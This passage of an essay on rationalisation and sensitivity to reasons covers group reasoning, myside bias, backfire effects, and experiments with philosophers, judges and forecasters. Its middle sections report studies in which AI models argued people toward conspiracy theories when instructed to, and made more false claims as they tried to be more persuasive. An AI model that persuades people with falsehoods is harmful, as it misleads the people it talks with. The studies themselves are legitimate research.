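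The results fit the theory well, with two qualifications. First, the main comparison leaves out about half the participants, and those left out had more often solved the problem, so the figures mostly describe weaker reasoners. Second, participants may not have been judging the arguments. A participant who had given a wrong answer now saw the right one on the screen, labelled as their own, and might have kept it out of loyalty to what they thought they had said. Loyalty can't explain why people rejected arguments for wrong answers more often than arguments for right ones, but recognising the right answer could, even if they barely looked at the argument.

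Participants were also too demanding. About four in ten of those who had been right rejected their own good argument when they thought it came from someone else.

### Groups and the four cards

Evidence that people can recognise a good argument comes from Wason's selection task. In 1998 David Moshman and Molly Geil gave the task to students working alone or in groups of five or six. The right cards were found by 9% of the individuals and 75% of the groups.

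A group might do better simply because it is more likely to include someone who knows the answer. If 9% of people can solve the problem alone, the chance that a group of five contains at least one of them is

1 − 0.91⁵ ≈ 0.38,

and for a group of six it is about 0.43. Even if every solver had persuaded the whole group, fewer than half of the groups should have succeeded. Some must have worked out the answer together, with members contributing different parts of it.

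Later experiments found smaller but still large improvements. Boris Maciejovsky and David Budescu reported in 2007 that 9% of individuals and 50% of groups solved the task. In a 2016 experiment by Mercier and others, 20% of individuals and 63% of groups solved it. Groups have also outperformed individuals on similar problems among five-year-olds, French and Japanese students, and adults in a traditional Maya community.

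Critics suggested that group members might simply defer to whoever seemed cleverest, or try harder in company. Mercier and Sperber answer that transcripts show most people changing their minds only after others had thoroughly convinced them they were wrong. They also note that people usually work less hard in groups than alone, and that higher pay rarely improves their reasoning. Mercier also describes a test in which people, working alone, read an argument for the right answer to problems like the bat and ball. Those who had been very sure of their wrong answer were as likely to change their minds as those who had not.

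But a correct argument doesn't always persuade people. Suppose a man buys a horse for $60, sells it for $70, buys it back for $80 and sells it for $90. He has made $10 twice, so his profit is $20. Many people subtract $10 because he bought the horse back for more than he had sold it for. Laura Macchi and Maria Bagassi found that people who made this mistake kept their answer after seeing the correct calculation unless the explanation also dealt with the supposed loss. Mercier and Sperber reply that the correct calculation was already part of these people's own reasoning, so it gave them no reason to drop the extra step. They accept that their theory would be in doubt if correct arguments failed more often than they succeeded.

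When everyone in a group already agrees, discussion can make their views worse. Each member contributes arguments for the shared opinion, nobody challenges them, and the group often ends up more extreme. Mercier and Sperber's theory predicts this, because nobody has a reason to scrutinise the arguments. For discussion to help, people who disagree also need some common interest in finding the right answer, which students solving a puzzle have and opposing lawyers don't.

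### How well people tell strong arguments from weak ones

Most everyday arguments can't be proved correct, as the answer to the selection task can, but some are stronger than others. In a 1979 experiment, Richard Petty and John Cacioppo gave students arguments for a new final examination that everyone would have to pass. A strong argument was that graduates of universities with such an exam earned higher starting salaries, with figures to support it. A weak one was that not having the exam broke a tradition dating back to the ancient Greeks. Strong arguments persuaded students much more than weak ones when the exam would affect the students themselves.

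One objection is that researchers chose the "strong" arguments by testing which ones people found convincing, so it is unsurprising that these arguments convinced people. Mercier and Sperber reply that the arguments also differ objectively, because salary data support the exam better than an appeal to the Greeks does.

People accept weaker reasons when little is at stake. In 1978 Ellen Langer and colleagues had someone ask to go ahead of others in the queue for a photocopier. When the person had five pages to copy, 60% agreed without hearing a reason, and 93% agreed if the person added "because I have to make copies", which explains nothing. With 20 pages, 24% agreed with or without that empty reason, and 42% agreed if the person gave a real one, being in a rush.

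Listeners may also judge an argument separately from the speaker's reputation. Emmanuel Trouche, Jing Shao and Mercier gave people equally strong arguments from sources they trusted or distrusted, and found that the source did not seem to affect how people rated the arguments. Mercier and Sperber call this result preliminary. They also point out that people can privately recognise a good argument and still refuse to say so, as a loyal party member might.

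### Whether myside bias benefits the arguer

The philosopher Sinan Dogramaci doubts that evolution would have favoured myside bias for the reason Mercier and Sperber give. Speakers would clearly benefit from making others believe whatever suited the speakers' interests. But in *What is the Function of Reasoning?*, Dogramaci (2020) points out that myside bias instead helps people spread the beliefs they already hold. If you convince your neighbour that you know the best place to find food, you may end up with less of it.

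He considers a speaker and a listener who disagree about whether it will rain. If they have the same evidence, the speaker is as likely as the listener to have misjudged the evidence, so on average she gains nothing by converting him. If she knows she has better evidence, she should just share it, which requires no bias. If she doesn't know whose evidence is better, always pushing her own view will spread her mistakes as often as her insights.

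Mercier and Sperber wrote in 2011 that people argue for whatever they benefit from others believing. That explains why a seller praises a car, but not why she would be biased in favour of her own sincere opinions. After reading a draft of Dogramaci's paper, Mercier proposed instead that each person should start by assuming her own beliefs are true and let listeners, who judge arguments objectively, sort the true from the false. Dogramaci replied that this doesn't explain why it is better to start by defending a belief than to become less sure of it on learning that someone disagrees.

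Mercier and Sperber's book *The Enigma of Reason* (2017) suggests that people with opposing biases can also divide up the work. In its example, two engineers, Ella and Dick, must choose between a suspension bridge and a cantilever bridge. If each lists the pros and cons of both designs, they compile eight lists in total. If Ella looks only for the pros of the suspension bridge and the cons of the cantilever, and Dick does the opposite, they need only four, and each can then judge the other's case.

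Dogramaci accepts that this might save effort on a hard engineering problem. But he thinks the reasons for and against most everyday choices are easy to find, and that when people miss them, the cause is usually myside bias.

His objection is strongest for beliefs about facts, such as the weather. When people have to decide something together, arguing for your own opinion is often a way of getting what you want. If Martin persuades Sarah to take the Brooklyn flat, for example, he gets to live there. Mercier and Sperber could therefore explain why people are biased when they argue about what to do, but would still need to explain why the bias extends to beliefs that have no bearing on a decision.

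Catarina Dutilh Novaes's *The enduring enigma of reason* also disputes Sperber and Mercier's view that myside bias is an adaptation. Their reply to her and other reviewers, *Why a modular approach to reason?* (2018), mainly defends a different idea, that reason is a specialised mental mechanism that produces intuitions about reasons.

None of these objections affects the experimental findings, because people could be biased when they make arguments and fair when they judge them even if this pattern evolved for some other reason or as a by-product.

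### Corrections that were supposed to backfire

If people were insensitive to reasons, corrections would leave false beliefs unchanged. In 2010 Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported that a correction could even strengthen a false belief, which they called a backfire effect. They gave students a mock news story in which President George W. Bush suggested that Iraq might have passed weapons to terrorists. Some students also read that an official investigation had found no stockpiles of weapons of mass destruction. Among conservatives, about a third of those who did not read the correction believed that Iraq had possessed such weapons just before the invasion, compared with nearly two-thirds of those who did.

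The experiment had only 130 participants, few of them conservatives. In a second experiment, the correction about Iraq did not backfire among conservatives as a whole, although one about tax cuts did. The idea that corrections can backfire became famous anyway. In a 2016 review, Mercier treated backfire as real and suggested that it happens because people judge an unwelcome argument fairly, then think of objections that nobody is there to answer.

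Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter looked for the backfire effect in more than 10,100 participants across 52 political issues, choosing topics where it seemed most likely. In their results, published in 2019, no correction backfired. People generally moved towards the facts, even when the facts embarrassed their own side. Nyhan and Reifler then worked with Wood and Porter to test corrections of false claims that Donald Trump had made during the 2016 campaign. The corrections made Trump's supporters more accurate about the facts but hardly changed their opinion of him.

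That last result fits the cause claim better than the insensitivity claim. The supporters changed their beliefs about crime or unemployment in response to evidence, so their support for Trump must have rested mostly on other things. A supporter who cited one of these false claims as her reason for backing him would have been rationalising, but she might also have had good reasons that the correction didn't affect.

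### Parallel persuasion

People with opposing views who receive the same information tend to move in the same direction by similar amounts, a pattern Alexander Coppock calls persuasion in parallel. His experiments on the death penalty with Andrew Guess found no polarisation. In a 2018 study, Coppock, Emily Ekins and David Kirby randomly assigned people to read one of five newspaper opinion articles. The articles shifted readers' views on the policies discussed by about half a point on a seven-point scale, and some of the shift remained a month later. Democrats, Republicans and independents all moved towards the author's position.

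The articles had almost no effect on opinions about other policies. If readers had only been trying to please the researchers or been put in an agreeable mood, they should have become more favourable to those too. They seem to have responded to what each article argued.

Parallel persuasion also explains how arguments can change minds without reducing disagreement. If supporters' ratings of a policy rise from 6 to 6.5 and opponents' ratings rise from 2 to 2.5, the gap is still 4 points. Someone who saw only the gap might conclude that neither side had been persuaded.

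### What philosophy students bought for lunch

People can change an opinion on a questionnaire without giving anything up, so Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer (2020) tested whether arguments change behaviour. They assigned 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes to study the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. Each student read an article on the topic, could watch a related video, and discussed it for 50 minutes in a small group led by a teaching assistant. The researchers later collected opinions from 1,032 students and 13,642 receipts from campus restaurants for 495 of them.

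After the class, 43% of students in the meat group agreed that eating meat from factory farms is unethical, compared with 29% in the charity group. Among purchases of at least $4.99, the share containing meat fell from 52% before the class to 45% afterwards in the meat group, and stayed at 52% in the charity group.

Students might give the answer they think a philosophy teacher wants, but they are less likely to choose lunch for that reason. If the extra 14% who came to think factory-farmed meat unethical had previously bought as much meat as anyone else, all of them would have had to give it up completely to produce the drop of about 7 points in meat purchases on their own. Other students probably cut down too, perhaps because they already thought eating meat was wrong and the class prompted them to act on that opinion.

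The researchers couldn't tell which part of the teaching changed what students bought. It might have been the article's reasoning, distressing images in the video, or the views of other students. In a follow-up with 730 students, they showed film of factory farms to only half. Opinions changed about as much without the film as with it, which makes the images a less likely explanation. Both versions included group discussion, so social influence could still be a cause.

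These students differ from the ones who kept condemning Julie and Mark after running out of reasons. To accept the argument about meat, they had to apply a principle that most of them probably already held, that it is wrong to cause suffering without a good reason. The interviewer in the dumbfounding study, by contrast, had to talk people out of a prohibition.

### Conversations with an AI about conspiracy theories

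Conspiracy theories are a harder test because many psychologists think people believe them to satisfy psychological needs and will therefore resist evidence. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suspected that earlier attempts to change believers' minds had failed because the counterevidence was too general. For example, if one person thinks the US government was behind the attacks of 11 September 2001 because of how the towers fell, and another thinks so because of something an official said, an argument about the towers' steel will do little to persuade the second person.

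"Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI" (2024) reports an experiment with 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory. Each person described the theory and the evidence that had convinced them. The AI model GPT-4 Turbo then argued against the theory over three rounds of conversation, responding to that evidence. Belief fell by about 20%, so someone who started at 80 on a 100-point scale would typically have ended at about 64. The effect was still there two months later. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and judged one misleading and none false.

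In September 2026 the researchers added a correction file to the paper's public data record, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. The record's abstract now gives 2,044 believers in the main analyses. *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, a separate study by Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, reports that the method also works on beliefs tied to a long-standing prejudice.

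A reduction of this size is strong evidence against the insensitivity claim, because participants chose theories they believed and had not asked to be talked out of them. But most of them kept their theory. The typical participant became less sure, which is a sensible response to a short conversation that answered some of her reasons.

The result might have come from people deferring to a computer that seemed impartial, or warming to its patience, rather than from the facts it gave them. In 2025 Esther Boissin, Thomas Costello and others tested the first possibility with 955 people. They told some that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to a human expert, and the conversations reduced belief by about the same amount in both groups. In another 2025 study, Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand found that the effect disappeared when they told the model to persuade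 people without using facts and evidence.

These experiments fit Mercier and Sperber's theory, but a 2026 study by Costello and others suggests that people may fail to notice when an argument relies on false claims. The researchers had 2,724 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with the model GPT-4o, which argued either for the theory or against it. The model was about as effective at raising belief as at lowering it. When the researchers told it to use only accurate information, it became much worse at promoting conspiracy theories. A further conversation that corrected the falsehoods reversed the increase in belief.

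In the 2024 experiment, then, people may have moved towards the truth partly because the AI was arguing for it. They responded to claims that would have been good reasons if true, but often couldn't tell whether the claims were true.

### Political persuasion and accuracy

The largest experiments of this kind concern politics. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 adults in Britain discuss one or more of 707 political issues with one of 19 AI models. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with statements about the issue on a 100-point scale, and the researchers measured persuasion as the difference in average opinion between people a model had tried to persuade and a comparison group.

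A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. For GPT-4.5, the difference was 52%. A month after the conversations with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of their effect remained.

The researchers randomly assigned the models different persuasion strategies. Telling a model to supply facts and evidence worked best, shifting opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 points for a model told only to be as persuasive as it could. Appealing to the listener's moral values did worse than this basic instruction, as did deep canvassing, in which the persuader listens to people's experiences and shares stories. Giving the model personal information about the listener added less than half a point on average. These results count against the view that persuasion mostly works by playing on identity or emotion.

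Conversations with more factual claims tended to shift opinions more, by about 0.3 points for each extra claim. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a model designed to be as persuasive as possible would make 22.1 claims per conversation and shift opinions by 15.9 points, compared with 5.6 claims and 9.4 points in the average condition. At 0.3 points each, the 16.5 additional claims would account for about 5 of the 6.5 points of difference.

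But when models produced more claims, more of them were false. Overall, the researchers rated 81% of the claims accurate. Asking the most persuasive models to focus on information lowered their share of accurate claims.

| Model | Accurate claims when told to use information | Accurate claims with other instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version | 62% | 78% |
| GPT-4.5, second study | 56% | 70% |
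| GPT-4.5, third study | 72% | 82% |

Another method produced the same trade-off on a smaller scale. The researchers had a model write at least 12 possible replies at each turn and sent the one that a second model predicted would be most persuasive. With open-source models, this raised persuasion by 2.3 points and cut the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points.

The falsehoods don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. They also found no sign that a false claim persuaded people more than a true one. The models probably persuaded people by saying a lot, and they made more mistakes as they said more.

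In 2025 Hause Lin and colleagues reported a similar pattern in experiments during elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. AI models that argued for a candidate changed people's preferences more than political advertisements usually do, and they relied mainly on facts and evidence. Some of their claims were false, and in all three countries the models arguing for right-wing candidates made more false claims.

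How well people judge an argument therefore depends on what they can check. Someone who hears why the 7 card matters can check the explanation and see that it is right, but someone who hears 22 claims about housing policy in nine minutes can judge only whether they would support the conclusion, not whether they are true. That listener could still allow for the speaker being an advocate. Since the researchers decided which side each model took, a long list of points in favour was little evidence of which side was right, like the clever arguer's list of signs on box B. Participants who treated the length of the list as evidence were responding to reasons without weighing them well.

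In ordinary life, people can look up a claim, ask a friend, hear the other side or walk away. Participants had to stay for only two turns to be paid, and they stayed for seven on average. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would choose such long and demanding political conversations with an AI outside a survey.

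## Studies of judges, philosophers and forecasters at work

Most participants in the experiments so far were students or members of the public, spending a few minutes on a question that hardly affected them. Professionals have more practice and more to lose. If people rationalise because they are careless or untrained, philosophers and judges should do it less than others, but if the cause is that arguments are easy to find, people who are good at finding them may do it more.

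### Philosophers and the order of two dilemmas

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, gave pairs of moral dilemmas to professional philosophers, other academics and people outside universities. In one dilemma, Push, someone saves five people from a runaway railway wagon by pushing a man into its path. In another, Switch, someone saves the five by diverting the wagon onto a sidetrack, where it kills one person. People tended to condemn Push whichever dilemma they read first, but they tended to accept Switch if they read it first and condemn it if they had already read Push.

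Among the philosophers, 73% rated the two actions the same if they read Push first, compared with 54% if they read Switch first. The other groups shifted by about as much. The 19-point gap is a minimum estimate of the share of philosophers whose answer depended on the order, and the share is higher if some moved the opposite way.

The researchers then asked about the doctrine of double effect, the principle that it is worse to kill someone as a means to an end than as a side effect, which would justify judging Push more harshly than Switch. Of the philosophers who had read Switch first, 62% endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who had read Push first. When the order of a second pair of dilemmas favoured the same conclusion, the figures were 70% and 28%. The order of Push and Switch did not have this effect in the other groups.

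Some philosophers seem to have reached a verdict partly because of the order in which they saw the dilemmas, and then chosen a principle to fit it. If so, the principle came after the verdict and did not cause it. A philosopher could reply that this is no fault, since testing principles against verdicts about cases is a standard method in ethics. But a verdict that depends on which dilemma came first is a poor test of a principle.

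Regina Rini raised another doubt. Philosophers have known these dilemmas for years, so they should remember their usual answer, and the order shouldn't matter. Perhaps those who shifted had never settled on an answer and would not have relied on one in their work. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, tested this with 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 other academics. They asked participants whether they already knew the dilemmas, had a stable opinion or were experts on the subject. They also made half wait 15 seconds before answering and encouraged them to consider other versions of each case.

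None of this reduced the effect. Across all participants, 45% rated Push and Switch the same when Push came first, against 24% when Switch came first. When Switch was paired with Push or a similar dilemma, 56% of professors specialising in ethics rated the two the same if Switch came second, against 26% if it came first. Participants in the reflection group took about twice as long over the dilemmas and were less likely to rate the two actions the same, but their verdicts were no less dependent on the order.

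The philosophers were also susceptible to framing. On a problem like the one about the disease, 79% chose the gamble when the options described deaths, compared with 32% when they described lives saved. The figures for other academics were 83% and 43%. David Mandel has suggested that people may read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which would give the two versions different meanings. But participants who had just seen the opposite version shifted towards the answers typical of that version, which Mandel's reading doesn't explain.

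However, the 2015 experiment did not reproduce the finding that bears most directly on rationalisation. Philosophers' views on double effect hardly varied with the order of the dilemmas, with 59% endorsing the principle in one order and 62% in the other. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that the choice of dilemmas affected views on a different principle, about whether harming someone face to face is better or worse than harming them less directly. Overall, there is strong evidence that order affects philosophers' verdicts but mixed evidence that it affects their principles.

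Horvath and Wiegmann (2021), in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, tested five other effects in a preregistered experiment. In one problem, a man on a pier can make a noise that draws a shark away from five swimmers and towards a fisherman. Laypeople were more likely to say he should do it if the question mentioned saving the swimmers than if it mentioned killing the fisherman, but the wording had no reliable effect on moral philosophers. The disease framing did affect the philosophers. Across all five problems, the effects were somewhat smaller for philosophers, but that could have been due to chance.

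### The argument that philosophers rationalise their theories

A philosopher may take years to develop a theory, so a survey about runaway wagons is a limited test of professional work. Schwitzgebel and Ellis argue that rationalisation is common in professional philosophy too. People care about moral and philosophical questions, and proof or experiment can't settle most of them. Philosophers also have to judge how plausible each premise is, which objections are serious and whose opinion matters, and their preferences can influence each judgement.

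Small biases can then add up. Suppose a philosopher weighs ten considerations and each time multiplies the odds on her favoured theory by 1.2 times as much as she should. Her odds will end up 1.2¹⁰, or about 6.2, times too high. If the considerations balance, she will be 86% sure of a theory that deserves 50%, though no single mistake was large enough for a colleague to notice.

Intelligence and introspection may offer little protection against bias. Schwitzgebel and Ellis cite evidence that the strength of myside bias is largely independent of intelligence, and that people see bias in others more readily than in themselves. They also cite Kahan's finding that people who reason more carefully are more biased, but later tests have given it little support. Their historical example is Immanuel Kant, who argued that women and servants should not vote and that masturbation was in one respect worse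 than suicide. They suspect that prejudice led him to these conclusions and that he found the arguments later, though they admit this is speculation.

Some evidence counts against the rationalisation view. In 2014 Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust compared professors' moral opinions with their behaviour. If ethicists used their skill to justify what they already did, their opinions should have matched their behaviour more closely than other professors' did, but the match was about equally weak for ethicists and other professors. Schwitzgebel and Ellis also accept that some philosophers have changed their minds against their own interests, such as those Peter Singer persuaded that they should give away much of their money.

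A different reply is that a philosopher's motives don't matter, because colleagues will reject bad arguments and keep good ones. The profession may even benefit from stubborn advocates of unpopular theories, much as Mercier and Sperber think biased people can reason well together. Schwitzgebel and Ellis answer that this works only if colleagues can recognise bad arguments, which is difficult in philosophy, and don't all share the same bias. A rationaliser also hides her real grounds, so her colleagues can't criticise them.

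### Judges and what they should ignore

Judges often know things that the law forbids them to use. *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?*, a 2005 article by Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski, tested whether judges can ignore them. The researchers gave written cases to judges at five conferences and randomly varied whether each case included the forbidden information.

In one case, judges had to set damages for a teacher who had lost an arm after being hit by a truck. Some judges read that the teacher's lawyer had asked for a particular sum in failed settlement talks. They also read a reminder that they could not use anything from those talks as evidence.

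| What the lawyer asked for | Average award | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| $175,000 | $612,000 | $500,000 |
| No figure (comparison group) | $1,396,000 | $600,000 |
| $10 million | $2,210,000 | $1,000,000 |
| No figure (comparison group) | $808,000 | $700,000 |

The lawyer's demand worked as an anchor, but it was also somewhat informative, since a lawyer who asks for $175,000 may know that the injury is worth no more. The same researchers also tested an irrelevant number, as they recount in The Volokh Conspiracy's *The Bizarre Effects of Anchoring*. They asked 526 judges to fine a noisy bar named after its street address. The median fine was $1,000 for "Roadhouse 58" and $1,683 for "Roadhouse 11,866", and seven judges fined the second bar exactly $11,866.

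Another case concerned a consultant who said that a film studio had promised him a producer's credit. Of the judges who read only the admissible evidence, 56% found in his favour. Others also heard about a recording in which he told his lawyer that he had been too nervous to ask for the credit. Most of these judges ruled that the recording was confidential and could not be used, but only 29% of those who did (7 out of 24) found for the consultant.

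A judge who ruled against him because of the recording would have to give another reason, such as doubts about the waitress who thought she had overheard the promise. That reason would be a rationalisation, but the judgement would be highly sensitive to evidence, since the recording was the best evidence in the case. The judges were not asked to write their reasons, so the experiment shows only that the forbidden evidence influenced them.

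Judges did ignore some information. According to Wistrich and colleagues, a confession that the police had obtained by violating the defendant's right to a lawyer did not affect judges' verdicts, and knowing what a search had uncovered did not affect their opinion of whether the police had had good enough grounds for it. In the earlier *Inside the Judicial Mind* (Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich, 2001), judges showed all five of the biases tested, though they seemed less susceptible than laypeople to two.

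### Parole decisions and meal breaks

Judges in these experiments knew that their answers would not send anyone to prison or lose anyone money. In 2011 Shai Danziger, Jonathan Levav and Liora Avnaim-Pesso published a study of 1,112 real rulings by Israeli parole boards, mostly on requests for parole. Two meal breaks divided the boards' day into three sessions. The boards granted about 65% of requests at the start of each session and almost none by the end. The researchers suggested that tired judges fall back on the easy option of leaving a prisoner where he is.

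If this is right, the judges' written reasons omitted an important cause of their decisions. But the researchers had not assigned the cases to times at random. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard asked people who worked with the boards how they ordered cases, and learned that prisoners without a lawyer usually came last in a session. About 15% of these prisoners won their requests, compared with 35% of those with lawyers. A board that heard the prisoners with lawyers first would therefore grant a smaller share of requests as the session went on, even if its judges never tired.

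Danziger and his colleagues replied that the decline remained after they allowed for legal representation. The difference between 35% and 15% is also too small to explain a fall from 65% to almost nothing by itself. But in 2016 Andreas Glöckner pointed out another possible cause. Granting a request took about seven minutes, while refusing one took about five. If judges avoid starting a long case just before lunch, the last cases in a session will mostly be short ones, which are usually refusals. His simulations showed that this could produce much of the pattern. Hunger might still have some effect, but researchers can't tell how much from these records. To measure it, they would need boards to hear cases in random order and fix the end of each session in advance.

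### How reasons written after a decision can limit it

Joseph Hutcheson, an American federal judge, wrote in 1929 that after studying a case he waited for a hunch about the right result. A judge who works this way does decide first and write the reasons afterwards. But the reasons can still affect the outcome, because the judge has to find support in the admissible evidence, deal with earlier cases and write something a higher court will accept. Judges sometimes say that an opinion "won't write", meaning that they tried to justify a result, failed and changed their minds.

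Having to write reasons limits a judge more when the law allows fewer results. A judge could defend an award of either $500,000 or $1 million for a lost arm, so having to write reasons would do little to counter the effect of the lawyer's demand. It would do more to stop a judge from awarding a plaintiff nothing when the defendant has admitted fault.

Experiments have found evidence both that judges' written reasons can omit what influenced them and that having to write reasons can improve their decisions. Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn (2016) gave 32 American federal judges an appeal to decide, with briefs and limited time. The judges were much more likely to uphold the conviction of an unsympathetic defendant than that of a sympathetic one, although the defendant's character was legally irrelevant. Their written reasons discussed law and policy and did not mention this influence. This is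 strong evidence, though from a small sample, that the reasons judges give may not be what caused their decisions. However, in a 2018 experiment with Chinese judges, John Zhuang Liu found that having to write reasons reduced the influence of legally irrelevant facts.

### Forecasters and the score

Forecasters who make predictions precise enough to check can find out whether they were right, which judges rarely do and philosophers almost never do. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock reported on predictions he had collected from 284 experts over about two decades. He asked some of them beforehand how likely an event would be if their own view was correct, and how likely it would be if a rival view was. Once the outcome was known, Bayes' rule could be used to calculate how far they should change their minds.

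Suppose an expert is 80% sure of his theory, and says that a government has a 20% chance of falling if he is right and a 60% chance if his rival is. If the government falls, the odds that his theory is right should drop from 4 to 1 to about 1.3 to 1 (4 × 0.2 ÷ 0.6), or a probability of 57%. Experts whose predictions failed generally lowered their confidence much less than their own earlier answers required, especially those committed to one big theory. Many said that what they had predicted had nearly happened, or would happen later. These excuses helped them keep more confidence than they should have, though they did give the evidence some weight.

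Tetlock and Barbara Mellers later led the Good Judgment Project, a team in a four-year forecasting tournament that an American intelligence research agency began in 2011. Thousands of volunteers gave probabilities for events such as elections and military clashes, and could revise them until the answer was known. The organisers used the Brier score, which in its simplest form is (f − o)², where f is the forecast and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, so a forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't.

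If the true chance of the event is p, the average penalty is

p(1 − p) + (f − p)².

The first term reflects how unpredictable the event is, and forecasters can't change it. The second is smallest when f equals p, so forecasters do best to report what they believe. Suppose new evidence raises the chance of a coup from 20% to 70%. A forecaster who stays at 20% adds 0.5², or 0.25, to his expected penalty, even if he can defend his original forecast impressively.

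A tournament therefore tests the insensitivity claim directly, because people who ignored evidence would leave their forecasts unchanged, and people who changed them for poor reasons would tend to lose accuracy. In 2020 Pavel Atanasov and colleagues, including Mellers and Tetlock, analysed more than 400,000 forecasts on nearly 500 questions. The most accurate forecasters revised often and by small amounts. The least accurate tended to restate their first forecast, roughly as the insensitivity claim predicts, or to make occasional large changes.

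We can't conclude that revising often makes people accurate. Frequent revisers also looked up more information and scored higher on tests of knowledge and open-mindedness, so a greater interest in the questions may explain all of this. The evidence about training is better because the project assigned it at random. Welton Chang and colleagues reported in 2016 that a tutorial of less than an hour improved Brier scores by 6% to 11% in each of four years, compared with no training. It taught forecasters, for example, to start from how often similar events had happened and to average different estimates.

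The average penalty fell only modestly, from roughly 0.30 to 0.27, but the gain came from teaching people explicit rules for reaching a judgement. If their reasoning had only justified forecasts they had already settled on, better rules should have improved their explanations but not their scores. The scores can't show whether the reasons a particular forecaster wrote down were the ones that led to her forecast.

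### How the three trades differ

| | Philosophers | Judges | Tournament forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback | Almost no agreed right answers | Appeals, which mostly test the law and the reasoning | A score for every question |
| Open criticism | Constant, from colleagues with rival views | Lawyers on both sides, and higher courts | Discussion among teammates, for those in teams |
| Personal stake | A reputation that may depend on one theory | Little to gain from either side, but a wish not to be overruled | A wish to score well, and usually little interest in which outcome occurs |

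The clearest difference between philosophers and forecasters is feedback. Philosophers receive more criticism, but their critics can test only the arguments they offer, and can't tell them how often they were wrong when they felt certain. After finding that expertise and reflection did not help, Schwitzgebel and Cushman suggested that training with feedback, as in the forecasting research, might work better. Professional experience of risk does not seem to be enough. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite a 2014 study by Valerie Reyna and colleagues in which the framing of the disease problem influenced intelligence officers more than students, although a wider review found no consistent difference between groups.

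Stakes may matter as much. A forecaster loses nothing by giving up her prediction that a government will survive, and may improve her score, whereas a philosopher who gives up a theory may lose the work she is known for. Tetlock's experts, who were often defending theories of their own, changed their minds less than they should have.

However, comparing the three groups can't show which of these differences matters. The forecasters volunteered, and those who disliked being wrong in public could drop out. The groups also faced different questions. An election has a result within months, whereas nobody knows what result would show that pushing the man was wrong. To separate the causes, researchers would have to vary them within one group, for instance by asking judges to predict whether the prisoners they release will reoffend and telling only half the judges how their predictions turned out.
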